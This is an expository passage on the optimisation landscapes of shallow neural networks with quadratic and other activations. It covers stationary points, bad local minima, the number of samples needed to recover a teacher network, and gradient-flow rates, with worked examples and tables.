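Without the random term, C = 0 might be one of the exceptional matrices. Bhojanapalli, Boumal and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed analysis for low-rank solutions to semidefinite programs in quadratic penalty form*, show that exceptions occur in a closely related problem, where general symmetric matrices replace x_ix_iᵀ. For every d ≥ 3 they construct d + 1 such matrices and targets that a single neuron fits perfectly, but a student with d − 1 neurons, one along each of the first d − 1 axes, is at a stationary point with positive loss and no negative curvature. For d ≥ 4, this example satisfies the width condition.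 G has a negative eigenvalue along the last axis, but moving the existing neurons in that direction also creates cross terms that exactly cancel the decrease in loss to second order. The construction does not use matrices of the form xxᵀ, so it is not a counterexample for a network trained on data, but it shows that counting dimensions cannot work without some way of excluding special cases.

Experiments suggest that the condition on m is far from necessary when the labels come from a teacher. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained quadratic students on labels from random teachers of the same width, with d = 20 and n = 100. They counted a teacher as free of bad minima if gradient descent reached a global minimum from every random start. The fitted success rate passed one half at m = 5.5, roughly where the number of hidden weights, md, exceeds n. Du and Lee's condition would require 14 neurons.

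In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) reach a related conclusion for Gaussian inputs when m and m* grow in proportion to d and n in proportion to d². With weight decay, they find a threshold width smaller than d. Gradient flow still reaches the global minimum over all positive semidefinite matrices if the network is wider than this threshold, and ends at a higher loss if it is narrower. Their derivation replaces the matrices xxᵀ by Gaussian ones and simplifies the late stage of training. They support these steps with simulations rather than a full proof.

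### Training the output weights, and deeper networks

Bad local minima reappear when training also updates the output weights. Kazemipour and colleagues show that, if the teacher's matrix is positive definite, a student of any width is at a bad local minimum when w_j = 0 and a_j < 0 for every neuron. This generalizes the bad minimum of (1 − aw²)².

A spare neuron with output weight a changes the loss by ε²a bᵀGb, so aG must be positive semidefinite at a point without negative curvature. The eigenvalues of G then cannot have opposite signs, but G need not be zero. Kazemipour and colleagues fix this by adding the squared norm of the input as a regressor, which gives the output an extra term α|x|² with a trainable coefficient α. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is E[(f(x) − y)|x|²], which is the trace of G. The trace is therefore zero at a stationary point, and because no two eigenvalues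 have opposite signs, G must be zero. If all inputs have the same length, the regressor is equivalent to a trainable constant added to the output.

The repaired loss still has some bad stationary points. For example, when every a_j and w_j is zero, the neurons affect the loss only at third order, so that point is a non-strict saddle unless it is optimal. The theorem therefore covers training rather than the whole landscape. If m ≥ d and the random initial weights are small in the output layer and large in the hidden layer, gradient descent ends with probability one either at a global minimum or at a point with negative curvature, which stochastic gradient descent then escapes. In experiments with d = 10 and 1,500 samples, students with the regressor reached the global minimum once m was at least 10, while unmodified students sometimes got stuck even at those widths.

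Another approach adds the penalty γ|WWᵀ − I|², which keeps W close to orthogonal. Kazemipour and colleagues start from zero output weights and an orthogonal W, and choose γ larger than the average squared label. The initial loss is then below γ, while any W that does not span all d directions has a penalty of at least γ. Gradient descent therefore cannot reach such a W if it never raises the loss. The theorem as stated overlooks some starting points where training fails. For Gaussian inputs, labels y = x₁x₂ and W equal to the identity, every gradient is zero at the start, so the weights never change, although the student could fit the labels exactly. A random rotation of W avoids this case.

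The result for deeper networks uses this orthogonality penalty, not the norm regressor. Each quadratic layer feeds into a linear layer, and two such pairs compute a polynomial of degree four. If the first pair has d² outputs, it can pass on every product x_ix_k, and the second pair then acts as an ordinary quadratic network on those products. Repeating the argument, Kazemipour and colleagues conclude that with a large enough penalty every stationary point is a global minimum or has negative curvature. The required width grows rapidly with depth. With L pairs, the first needs d^(2^(L−1)) outputs, which is 10,000 for d = 10 and L = 3. Linear regression on all products of degree 2^L can compute anything that a network that wide can. The theory does not explain why two-pair networks trained to tell similar handwritten digits apart, with d = 11, reached the global minimum with far fewer than the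 prescribed 121 outputs from the first pair.

### Where the proof breaks for other activations

The squared error is convex in the network's predictions for any activation. With a non-quadratic activation, however, a stationary point in the weights may not correspond to a minimum of that convex problem.

For z², the same matrix G appears in the gradient of every neuron, so d independent neurons determine it completely. For a general activation, the condition on neuron j is E[(f(x) − y)σ′(w_j·x)x] = 0. Here σ′ weights the inputs differently for each neuron, so d neurons no longer force the error to vanish. Polynomials of higher degree are an intermediate case. For z^p, G becomes a symmetric array with p indices and (d+p−1 choose p) separate entries, and each neuron gives only d equations. Arjevani and colleagues show that, apart from four small exceptions, the minimum width at which networks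 with trainable output weights cover a full-dimensional set of polynomials is the number of entries divided by d, rounded up. With d = 10, that is 22 neurons for z³ and 72 for z⁴. From that width on, every bad local minimum lies in a set of zero volume, where small changes to the weights cannot move the output in every possible direction. That set can contain bad minima even in very wide networks.

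The step that uses z also fails. It works for quadratic neurons because multiplying W on the right by an orthogonal matrix leaves WWᵀ unchanged. If the neurons' weight vectors are linearly dependent, some such matrix makes one of them zero, and that neuron is then free to move. Three tanh or ReLU neurons with two-dimensional inputs also have linearly dependent weight vectors, but in general none of the neurons is redundant.

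A local minimum with a neuron at zero is guaranteed to be global only for some activations. A small quadratic neuron computes a scaled-down copy of a large one, so if adding a small neuron cannot lower the loss, adding a large one cannot either. A small tanh neuron is almost linear, so testing it does not show whether a large one would lower the loss. ReLU neurons do scale like quadratic ones, since max(εb·x, 0) = ε max(b·x, 0) for positive ε, so any local minimum of a ReLU student with output weights of one and a neuron at zero is global. But a ReLU student can also have bad local minima where no neuron is at zero, and extra width does not always remove them. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a teacher with three ReLU neurons and two inputs for which a bad local minimum exists at every student width from three up.

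## Quadratic networks narrower than the input

The proof for wide quadratic students does not apply when m < d. But for Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, a short calculation is enough to find every stationary point. If all output weights are positive, none of these points is a bad local minimum, whatever the widths of student and teacher. With uniformly distributed inputs, however, even a student with one neuron can get stuck in a bad local minimum.

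### The complete list

It is convenient here to average the neurons' outputs instead of adding them, which only rescales the weights. The student then outputs xᵀAx, and the label is xᵀA*x. For Gaussian inputs and any symmetric matrix Δ, the mean of xᵀΔx is tr Δ and the mean of its square is 2|Δ|² + (tr Δ)², where |Δ|² is the sum of the squared entries. The population loss is therefore

L(A) = |A − A*|² + ½(tr(A − A*))².

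The second term penalises a wrong mean output. Arjevani and colleagues point out that every rotationally symmetric input distribution gives the same loss up to a constant factor, so the list below also holds for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

Let W have the columns w_j/√m, so that A = WWᵀ. As before, W is a stationary point exactly when GW = 0, and here G = 2(A − A*) + tr(A − A*)I. Write δ = ½ tr(A* − A) for half the shortfall in the student's mean output. Multiplying GW = 0 by Wᵀ gives

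A² − δA = A*A.

The left side is symmetric, so A*A is symmetric, which means A and A* share a set of eigenvectors. If a shared eigenvector v_i has eigenvalue λ_i in A* and a_i in A, then a_i² − δa_i = λ_ia_i. So either a_i = 0 or a_i = λ_i + δ.

Let S be the set of eigenvectors that the student keeps, meaning those with a_i ≠ 0. It has at most m members, because A has rank at most m. Putting the a_i into the definition of δ gives

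δ = (sum of the left-out λ_i) / (2 + |S|).

The difference A − A* has eigenvalue δ on S and −λ_i elsewhere, and its trace is −2δ, so the loss is

L = (sum of the left-out λ_i²) + (sum of the left-out λ_i)² / (2 + |S|).

The student thus copies some of the teacher's eigenvectors and increases all their eigenvalues by the same amount, which compensates for part of the missing output. Conversely, every set of at most m eigenvectors gives a stationary point. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023) derived this list of stationary points in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*. For A* = vvᵀ and m = 1, these are the stationary points already found for a single quadratic neuron.

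For a case with more structure, take d = 3 and A* = diag(2, 1, 0), which a teacher with two neurons can produce.

| Kept eigenvectors | δ | Eigenvalues of A | Loss | Type if m = 1 | Type if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 9.5 | local maximum | local maximum |
| 1 | 1/3 | 7/3, 0, 0 | 4/3 | global minimum | strict saddle |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0, 5/3, 0 | 16/3 | strict saddle | strict saddle |
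| 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 8 | strict saddle | strict saddle |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | – | global minimum |
| 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 9/4, 0, 1/4 | 1.25 | – | strict saddle |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 0, 3/2, 1/2 | 5 | – | strict saddle |

The lowest loss a student with one neuron can reach is 4/3, but a student with two neurons and the same loss is at a saddle.

### Why only the best choice is a minimum

Suppose the student keeps v_i and leaves out v_j, although λ_j is larger than λ_i. Rotate all its weight vectors by an angle θ in the plane of v_i and v_j. The eigenvalues of A stay the same, but the eigenvector v_i becomes cos θ v_i + sin θ v_j. Neither |A| nor tr A changes, so the loss changes only through the overlap tr(AA*), and the change is

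−2a_i(λ_j − λ_i) sin²θ.

This is negative for every small θ, so the point is a strict saddle. In the example with m = 1, rotating the neuron by θ from the second axis towards the first gives a loss of 16/3 − (10/3) sin²θ. A quarter turn reduces the loss to 2, and lengthening the neuron then reduces it to the minimum of 4/3.

If the student keeps fewer than m eigenvectors, the extra-neuron argument from the wide case applies. Adding a small neuron along a left-out eigenvector v_j changes the loss in proportion to v_jᵀGv_j = −2(λ_j + δ). This is negative unless δ = 0, in which case every left-out eigenvalue is zero and the student already matches the teacher.

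The only candidates left are the sets that contain the m largest eigenvalues. The loss grows without bound as the weights grow, so a global minimum exists, and it must correspond to one of these sets. If eigenvalues are tied, several sets may qualify, but they all have the same loss. The landscape is therefore benign for every m, m* and d, and all its saddles are strict.

Arjevani and colleagues reach the same eigenvalues and the same shift δ by a geometric argument, for teachers with d distinct, non-zero eigenvalues. They also count the downhill directions, and when all eigenvalues are positive and |S| = m, there is one for each pair in which a left-out eigenvalue exceeds a kept one. This agrees with the rotation argument.

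### Output weights of both signs

The theorem by Arjevani and colleagues also covers trainable output weights, which let A and A* have negative eigenvalues. The formulas for δ and the loss still hold, but for a negative a_i, rotating towards a larger eigenvalue raises the loss, so negative neurons end up on the most negative eigenvalues.

A student can then have the wrong number of negative neurons. In the paper's example, the teacher's eigenvalues are −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5, and the student has three neurons. Keeping −4, 3 and 5 gives the global minimum, with loss 5.2. Keeping −4, −2 and 5 gives a bad local minimum, with loss 13.2. No rotation lowers this loss. To improve, the student would have to turn a negative neuron into a positive one, and the neuron would have to shrink to zero on the way.

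The classification gives six candidate minima for this teacher, counting matrices of rank one, two and three. The extra-neuron test, applied to the idle neurons, shows that only four of these candidates are minima in weight space. In 1,000 training runs on 50,000 Gaussian inputs, students ended near four of the six candidates.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Now let the input coordinates be independent with mean zero, variance one and fourth moment μ₄. A Gaussian has μ₄ = 3. For other values the loss gains the term

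½(μ₄ − 3) × (sum of the squared diagonal entries of A − A*).

This term depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating the weights can now change the loss. Arjevani and colleagues consider a student with one neuron, inputs with very heavy tails (μ₄ at least 10d), and a diagonal A* with distinct positive diagonal entries that differ by at most a factor of two. They show that there are (3^d − 1)/2 non-zero stationary matrices A, compared with d in the Gaussian case. For d = 10, that is 29,524 instead of 10.

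They count these points without sorting them into minima and saddles, but the sorting follows from their formula for the loss. When A* is diagonal, the loss depends on w only through the squares u_i = w_i², and for μ₄ ≥ 3 it is convex in u. At any of these points without negative curvature, the derivative with respect to u_i is zero where w_i ≠ 0 and nonnegative where w_i = 0. Those are the conditions for the minimum of a convex function over u_i ≥ 0, so the point is a global minimum. Therefore, 512 of the 29,524 points are global minima, which differ only in the relative signs of the coordinates of w, and the rest are strict saddles.

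Light tails are worse. Inputs that are uniform on an interval have μ₄ = 1.8, and the same formula then produces bad minima in the example A* = diag(2, 1, 0) with m = 1. A neuron along any of the three axes is now at a local minimum, with losses of about 0.62, 2.49 and 4. The third axis is one that the teacher ignores entirely. The reason is that (w·x)² varies least when w lies along an axis:

E[(w·x)⁴] = 3|w|⁴ − 1.2(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴).

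When the neuron rotates from the third axis towards the first by a small angle θ, better alignment lowers the loss by 2.67θ², but the extra variation raises it by 3.33θ². The second effect is absent with Gaussian inputs. The point on the second axis changes from a saddle to a minimum once μ₄ drops below about 2.3. A student with three neurons has no bad minima here, since the theorem for m ≥ d holds for any data.

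Arjevani and colleagues repeated their five-eigenvalue teacher experiment with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The students reached 42 distinct end states, compared with 5 for Gaussian inputs. This fits the calculation, but the uniform inputs were also smaller, which slows training at a fixed learning rate, so some of the 42 may come from runs that had not converged.

### How much width gradient flow needs

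With Gaussian inputs and positive output weights, every critical point of the loss that isn't a global minimum is a saddle. Martin and colleagues prove that gradient flow from a random start converges with probability one. If m ≥ m*, it ends at A = A*, so a student as wide as the teacher is enough. If m < m* and the teacher's non-zero eigenvalues are distinct, it ends at an A whose non-zero eigenvalues are the teacher's m largest, each raised by δ. Gradient flow generally doesn't recover the teacher's individual neurons in either case, because many sets of weight vectors give the same A.

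When m* < d, extra student neurons slow the last stage of training. If time is scaled so that gradient flow is dW/dt = −GW, and μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of A*, the loss falls as e^(−4μt) at matched width but only as 1/t² for any wider student. When both m and m* are at least d, it falls as e^(−8μt).

The example A* = diag(2, 1, 0) shows where the 1/t² comes from. With m = 3, the student starts with a third eigenvalue a that must shrink to zero. Late in training, the other two eigenvalues adjust quickly to a, which leaves da/dt = −5a². So a ≈ 1/(5t), and the loss is about 1/(20t²). At t = 10 this is 5 × 10⁻⁴, while e^(−4t) is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Surplus ReLU neurons similarly slowed the learning of a single teacher neuron.

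Martin and colleagues then let m, m* and d grow in proportion, with orthonormal teacher vectors and orthonormal initial student vectors. They measure the overlap tr(AA*)/(|A||A*|), which is 1 for a perfect match. It starts at √(mm*)/d and, over times proportional to d, rises towards 1 if m ≥ m* and otherwise towards √(m/m*), the highest overlap possible for a student of that width. A student with half as many neurons as the teacher, for example, has a final overlap of 0.71. In simulations with Gaussian instead of orthonormal vectors, training behaved similarly, but the limiting curves were different.

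### Leaving the plateau

One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses a new example at each step and then discards it. With a small learning rate, it closely follows gradient flow on the population loss. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues analyse this method in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), for very large d, fixed m and m*, and orthogonal teacher neurons of length one. The teacher matrix then has m* eigenvalues equal to 1/m*, and the rest are zero.

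Randomly initialized student neurons are almost orthogonal to all the teacher neurons. At first only the lengths of the student neurons change, and they settle at |w_j|² = m/(m + 2). This is the stationary point at which the student keeps m eigenvectors with teacher eigenvalue zero, where δ is 1/(m + 2) and the loss is 1/m* + 1/(m + 2). Training then stays on a plateau near this saddle. With d = 10,000, m = 6 and m* = 3, the Hessian there has 18 negative eigenvalues. It also has 59,961 zero eigenvalues, because the student can swap one direction with teacher eigenvalue zero for another without changing the loss.

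The overlap of each student neuron with each teacher neuron grows exponentially on the plateau, and the neurons do not affect one another while the overlaps are small. In a numerical search, the best learning rate was proportional to m. With that scaling, the overlaps grow as e^(8t/m*), where t is proportional to the number of examples divided by d. Growing from 1/√d to order one takes a time of about (m*/16) ln d, which doesn't depend on m. A wider student has only a slightly larger prefactor on the exponential. For m* = 3 and d = 10,000, the formula in Bocchi and colleagues implies that a very wide student leaves the plateau about 5% sooner than one with three neurons.

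After the plateau, a student with m ≥ m* reaches zero loss. The solutions form a continuous family, which has 12 dimensions for m = 6 and m* = 3. A student that starts with orthogonal neurons of equal length ends at the solution closest to its starting weights. The paper lists only stationary points where the student lies entirely inside or entirely outside the span of the teacher's neurons. The full classification also includes mixed ones, such as the saddle with loss 1.25 in the table.

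When the teacher's eigenvalues differ, the student learns them one after another. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers with eigenvalues λ_j = j^(−p) whose width grows as d raised to a power below one. The paper uses the activation z² − 1, which makes the mean output zero and removes the trace term from the loss. The shift δ then disappears, and a student at a stationary point exactly matches the eigenvalues it keeps.

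Early in training, the student's component along the j-th eigenvector grows at a rate proportional to λ_j, so it takes a time proportional to (log d)/λ_j to become large. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that in the limit of large d, the student learns each eigenvector abruptly, at its own time. For p = 1, in suitable units, it learns the first at time 1, the second at time 2 and so on, until it has used all its neurons. If the teacher is wide, the loss falls to about 39% of its initial value after the first eigenvector, 24% after the second and 17% after the third. These drops approximate a smooth curve that falls roughly as 1/t, until the loss levels off at about 1/m because the student has only m neurons.

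If p is below ½, the eigenvalues decay so slowly that no small group of them dominates, and the student needs a width comparable to the teacher's. With equal eigenvalues (p = 0), a student half as wide as the teacher removes only half of the initial loss. The paper proves corresponding rates for one-pass stochastic gradient descent with weight vectors kept orthonormal. For p above ½, this algorithm needs a number of examples about d times the gradient-flow time, up to logarithmic factors.

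## Quadratic networks trained on a finite sample

In the cases so far, training fails by stopping at a positive loss. With a finite sample, it can also fail by reaching zero loss at a network that differs from the teacher.

When d = 2 and the teacher has the single neuron (1, 0), the label of x is x₁². Suppose the sample consists of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 1. A student with A = diag(a, 1 − a) fits both labels for every a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 it outputs x₂², which ignores x₁, the only coordinate that affects the label. Its population loss is 2, higher than the 1.5 of a student that always outputs zero. Adding the input (2, 1), with label 4, forces a = 1 and so identifies the teacher.

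A student fits the sample when xᵀ(A − A*)x = 0 for every training input x. The positive semidefinite matrices A that satisfy this form a convex set containing A*. If the set contains any other matrix, it also contains the whole segment between that matrix and A*, so zero training loss doesn't identify the teacher. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) calls these other solutions spurious minima. They are global minima of the empirical loss, and only their population loss is bad, so they don't conflict with the theorem that students with m ≥ d have no bad local minima on any data.

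### How many samples a wide student needs

A symmetric d by d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and each sample gives one linear equation for them. With d(d + 1)/2 Gaussian samples, A* is the only solution. Fewer can be enough, because A must also be positive semidefinite. For example, if the teacher always outputs zero, the student must satisfy xᵀAx = 0 on every training input. For a positive semidefinite A this means Ax = 0, so d independent inputs force A = 0.

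Sarao Mannelli and colleagues study students with m ≥ d and Gaussian inputs. For a teacher with one neuron, they prove a threshold at n = 2d samples as d grows. At or below it, the probability that solutions other than the teacher exist tends to one. Above it, there is a positive probability that the teacher is the only solution.

In the proof, we suppose that A fits the sample and differs from A*. Then C = A − A* has at most one negative eigenvalue, because A* has rank one. If it had none, d independent inputs would force C = 0. So C has exactly one, and all the inputs lie on the surface of the double cone xᵀCx = 0. Changing an input's sign doesn't change its label, so we can flip inputs until they all lie on the same half of this surface. The solid half-cone it bounds is convex, so no input can lie strictly inside the cone that the inputs generate. A theorem by Cover and Efron gives the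 expected number of random vectors on the edge of the cone they generate. This is nearly all of them up to n = 2d and stays at about 2d for larger n, so some inputs must then lie inside.

Both halves of this argument are incomplete. Below 2d, it doesn't prove that other solutions exist, because vectors on the edge of a common cone need not lie on the surface of an elliptical one. Above 2d, the count applies to a typical choice of signs, but another solution could rely on an unusual choice. The simulations are also inconclusive. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimated the threshold from how training time grows as n/d decreases, and found 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4 for d = 4, 8, 16 and 32. The last estimate has a confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.8. The theory predicts 2 − 1/d, which is 1.97 at d = 32, and the last two estimates exceed its predictions.

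For wider teachers they offer a count that they describe as heuristic. In the d − m* directions that the teacher ignores, the student's matrix must be positive semidefinite and must come out as zero. As in the case of the zero teacher, this takes only d − m* equations instead of (d − m*)(d − m* + 1)/2. Subtracting the difference from d(d + 1)/2 gives

n_c = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2 for m* < d.

With d = 8 and m* = 2, the full count is 36. The teacher ignores 6 directions, which reduces the count by 21 − 6 = 15 equations to n_c = 21. A student with 8 neurons has 64 weights, about three times the number of samples, but by this count it can still recover the teacher. The formula for n_c also equals the number of free parameters in a quadratic student with m* + 1 neurons. The counting argument isn't a proof, because each sample constrains the ignored directions and the teacher's own directions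 together. Simulations at d = 4, 8 and 16 roughly agree with the formula.

Gradient flow does reach these solutions. If m ≥ d and the initial weights are random, it converges with probability one to a matrix with zero training loss. On the population loss, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues prove that

L(t) ≤ L(0)/(1 + cL(0)t)

for a constant c > 0 that depends on the starting point and the teacher. The true rate is faster, and when m* < d it is the 1/t² already derived. In their simulations, the training loss fell as 1/t² when the student found the teacher and exponentially when it ended at a wrong network. A wrong solution usually has no zero eigenvalues, so the student skips the slow shrinking of spare eigenvalues that causes the 1/t² rate.

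### What a single student neuron needs

The population loss of a student with one neuron has no bad local minima, but when trained on a small multiple of d samples, the student can get stuck at positive loss. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, trained such students with d = 16,384, keeping the length of the weight vector fixed. With 6d samples the loss never reached zero. With 12d only some runs reached zero loss, and with 18d and 24d the loss quickly fell to zero.

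They also trained students on shuffled labels, which no neuron can fit, and the loss settled at a plateau. Students with the correct labels first approached the same plateau, and whether they left it depended on the Hessian there. With few samples, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. With more samples, one eigenvalue splits off from the others and becomes negative, and its eigenvector points partly towards the teacher, so the minima that trapped the student become saddles. An approximate calculation with methods from statistical physics gives n = 13.8d as the point where this happens for very large d. Fewer samples are enough in smaller dimensions, and a student with d = 2,048 escaped with 10d samples.

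Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite this work for a figure of about 7d samples and compare it with 2d for a student with m ≥ d. Whichever figure is right, the wide student needs several times fewer samples. The data contain the same information in both cases, so the gap comes from gradient descent. For one teacher neuron and large d, no method beats random guessing with fewer than d/2 samples, and a message-passing algorithm recovers the teacher from 1.13d.

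Extra neurons already help at the random starting point. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, calculate how many samples are needed for the Hessian at random initial weights to have a lowest eigenvalue separate from the rest, with an eigenvector that points partly towards the teacher. They use a squared loss that gives less weight to examples with large labels. With a few exceptions, adding student neurons lowers the required number, which approaches m*d/2 for very wide students. For one teacher neuron, this limit is d/2, the number below which no method works.

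The number of samples needed also depends on the loss. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that if a single neuron is trained to maximise the correlation between its output and the label rather than minimise the squared error, gradient flow learns nothing about the teacher unless n grows at least as fast as d log d. The estimate of 13.8d suggests, but does not prove, that the squared loss does not need the logarithmic factor.

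### Teachers that use every input direction

Positive semidefiniteness no longer reduces the number of samples needed when A* has full rank, which requires m* ≥ d. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, prove that the exact threshold is then d(d + 1)/2 samples. With at least that many samples from a continuous distribution, every student that fits the sample perfectly equals the teacher, whatever the student's width. With fewer samples, for every student width of at least d, some student fits the sample perfectly but differs from the teacher elsewhere.

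With too few samples, some non-zero symmetric matrix C satisfies xᵀCx = 0 on every training input, so A* + sC fits the sample as well as the teacher's matrix A* does. Because all eigenvalues of A* are positive, A* + sC remains positive semidefinite for small s. Moving s far enough from zero, in one direction or the other, brings the smallest eigenvalue to zero. The student with this matrix still has zero training loss but ignores a direction that the teacher uses.

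Losing a direction has a minimum cost. A student with rank below d is one that d − 1 neurons could produce, so for Gaussian inputs its lowest population loss follows from the list of stationary points for narrow students. The best such student leaves out only the smallest eigenvalue λ of A*, and its loss is

λ²(1 + 1/(d + 1)).

Gamarnik and colleagues call this an energy barrier. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that it lies between λ² and 1.5λ², and they prove similar bounds for other inputs with independent, centred coordinates. When the sample size is a sufficiently high power of d, they prove that every student with rank below d has an empirical loss of at least half the lower bound.

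If the student's weight vectors span all d directions, a zero gradient implies zero loss, by the same argument as in the proof for m ≥ d. All spurious stationary points therefore lie at or above the barrier. Gradient descent that starts below the barrier and never raises the loss cannot approach a saddle, so it converges in a number of steps polynomial in d without added noise.

A student can start below the barrier if the teacher is very wide and random. When the teacher's weights are independent with variance one, the squared distance between A* and the identity matrix is about d²/m*. A student that starts with A equal to the identity then has a loss of about that size, while the barrier is close to 1. Gamarnik and colleagues therefore require the common width of student and teacher to exceed a large constant times d². Their guarantee that the trained student is also close to the teacher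 requires more than d¹⁸ samples, or 10¹⁸ for d = 10. They suggest that this exponent can be improved. The exact threshold for perfect fits is far smaller, at 55 samples for d = 10.

The theorem of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues for teacher labels applies only when the number of samples is at most a constant times d². If the constant is below one half, the number of samples is always less than d(d + 1)/2, so a perfect fit to a full-rank teacher does not guarantee accurate predictions on new inputs.

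### Widths that grow with the input dimension

Both problems can occur with between one and d neurons. Martin and colleagues (2026) analyze this range when m, m* and d grow in proportion and n grows as d². They use the activation z² − |w|², which subtracts each neuron's mean output.

The analysis relies on two steps that lack a full proof. It replaces the matrices xxᵀ with Gaussian ones, and it uses a calculation from statistical physics to reduce training to a simpler random process. Runs at d = 150 gave nearly the same training curves with and without the Gaussian replacement. To simplify late training, the analysis also assumes that the student has forgotten the early stages. The resulting equation has an exact solution, and Martin and colleagues prove what limit the solution converges to and how fast. The predictions closely match gradient descent at d = 100, and for m ≥ d they agree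 with the formulas that Erba and colleagues derived by another method.

With weight decay, gradient flow ends at a matrix built from

A* + √ξ G − qI,

where G is a random symmetric matrix. The number ξ measures the noise caused by the limited sample, and q grows out of the weight decay. The student keeps the m largest positive eigenvalues of this matrix and sets the rest to zero. If only 60 of 100 eigenvalues are positive, a student with 60 neurons ends at the same matrix as one with 100. That number is the threshold width that gradient flow needs to reach the global minimum over all positive semidefinite matrices. Stronger weight decay lowers the threshold, and label noise tends to raise it.

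Narrower students, which Martin and colleagues describe as trapped, do not necessarily end at bad local minima, because a student with too few neurons may be unable to do better. To test this, they add random noise to gradient flow and calculate where the weights settle as the noise is reduced. The weights concentrate on the global minima for the given width, which have the same properties as the end points of gradient flow. So the narrower student has probably found the best network of its size, under assumptions similar to those above. In the limit of large d, its squared distance from the end point falls as 1/t, more slowly than the 1/t³ rate above the threshold width.

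Recovering the teacher exactly requires labels without noise, a student at least as wide as the teacher, and weight decay that is either absent or vanishingly small. The two cases give different thresholds. For a teacher with 50 neurons and d = 100, the formulas of Martin and colleagues give the following sample sizes, to leading order in d:

| Student width | Perfect fit is unique near the end point | Recovery without weight decay | Recovery with vanishing weight decay |
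|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,750 | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| 55 | 4,085 | 3,988 | 4,055 |
| 60 | 4,258 | 4,200 | 4,177 |
| 75 or more | 4,375 | 4,375 | 4,222 |

The third column, a conjecture based on simulations, is the smaller of the second column and the number of free parameters in the student's matrix, about md − m²/2. The fourth column follows from the solved equation. A wider student needs more samples, but at most 17% more than a student of the teacher's width, and the number stops rising beyond 75 neurons. For most intermediate widths, training finds the teacher while other perfect fits still exist nearby. Without weight decay, if the sample is too small for a unique fit, the fit the student reaches depends on the scale of its initial weights.

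For a teacher much narrower than d and a student with at least d/2 neurons, the threshold for a unique fit is d²/4, far above the 2d of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues. Martin and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how m* scales with d. A more direct explanation is the mean subtracted in the activation. With that activation, adding a multiple of the identity to A changes the output by a multiple of |x|² − d, which is small compared with d for every Gaussian input. When n is below about d²/4, a correction to the identity makes the change exactly zero on the whole sample. With plain z², adding any non-zero positive semidefinite matrix raises the output on some training input once the inputs span all directions, so this family of wrong solutions doesn't exist.

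Vanishing weight decay removes most of the difference, because it selects the fit with the smallest trace, and with plain z² the average label already reveals the trace. The recovery threshold with vanishing weight decay should therefore also indicate when a student with m ≥ d and plain z² has a unique fit. For d = 1,000 and m* = 10, this threshold is about 23,000 samples and the heuristic count n_c is 10,945, so the heuristic count is probably too low for large d. For d = 16 and m* = 2, the two counts are about 47 and 45, too close to distinguish in the simulations at d ≤ 16. As m*/d shrinks further, the formula for the threshold approaches 3m*d. Extending this limit to a single teacher neuron, which the derivation doesn't cover, would give 3d instead of 2d, and the rising estimates up to d = 32 are compatible with that.

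## Smooth activations such as erf, tanh and softplus

The proofs for quadratic networks rely on the student's output depending on its weights only through the matrix A. With erf, tanh, the sigmoid or softplus, which is log(1 + e^z), no single matrix determines the output. For Gaussian inputs the population loss still has an exact formula, but the formula involves infinitely many arrays for comparing student and teacher instead of one matrix. The known theorems are therefore weaker, and cover only a neighbourhood of the teacher, particular stationary points, or a loss redesigned to have no bad minima.

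### The loss as a sum of tensor terms

The Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, … have degrees 0, 1, 2, … and are orthonormal under the standard normal distribution: E[h_j(z)h_k(z)] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The first four are 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. Each activation considered here is a weighted sum of them,

σ(z) = c₀h₀(z) + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + …, with c_k = E[σ(z)h_k(z)].

For two vectors u and v of length one, E[h_j(u·x)h_k(v·x)] equals (u·v)^k if j = k and 0 otherwise. The number (u·v)^k is also the inner product of the tensor powers u^⊗k and v^⊗k, where u^⊗k is the array of all d^k products of k coordinates of u. Expanding the squared error therefore gives, for weight vectors of length one,

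2L = Σ_k c_k² |Σ_j w_j^⊗k − Σ_r w*_r^⊗k|².

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, prove this formula for general output weights, which multiply the tensor powers. The k = 0 term compares the numbers of neurons in the student and teacher, the k = 1 term compares the sums of their weight vectors, and the k = 2 term compares the matrices mA and m*A*. For z², only c₀ = 1 and c₂ = √2 are non-zero, so only the k = 2 term depends on the directions of the weights. If the weight vectors don't have unit length, each neuron has its own coefficients, which are those of σ(|w_j|z).

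| Activation | Degrees that can appear | Lowest degree above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z² | 0, 2 | none |
| erf, tanh | 1, 3, 5, … | 3 |
| sigmoid | 0, 1, 3, 5, … | 3 |
| softplus, ReLU | 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 4 |

Softplus has no odd degrees above one because it equals z/2 plus an even function.

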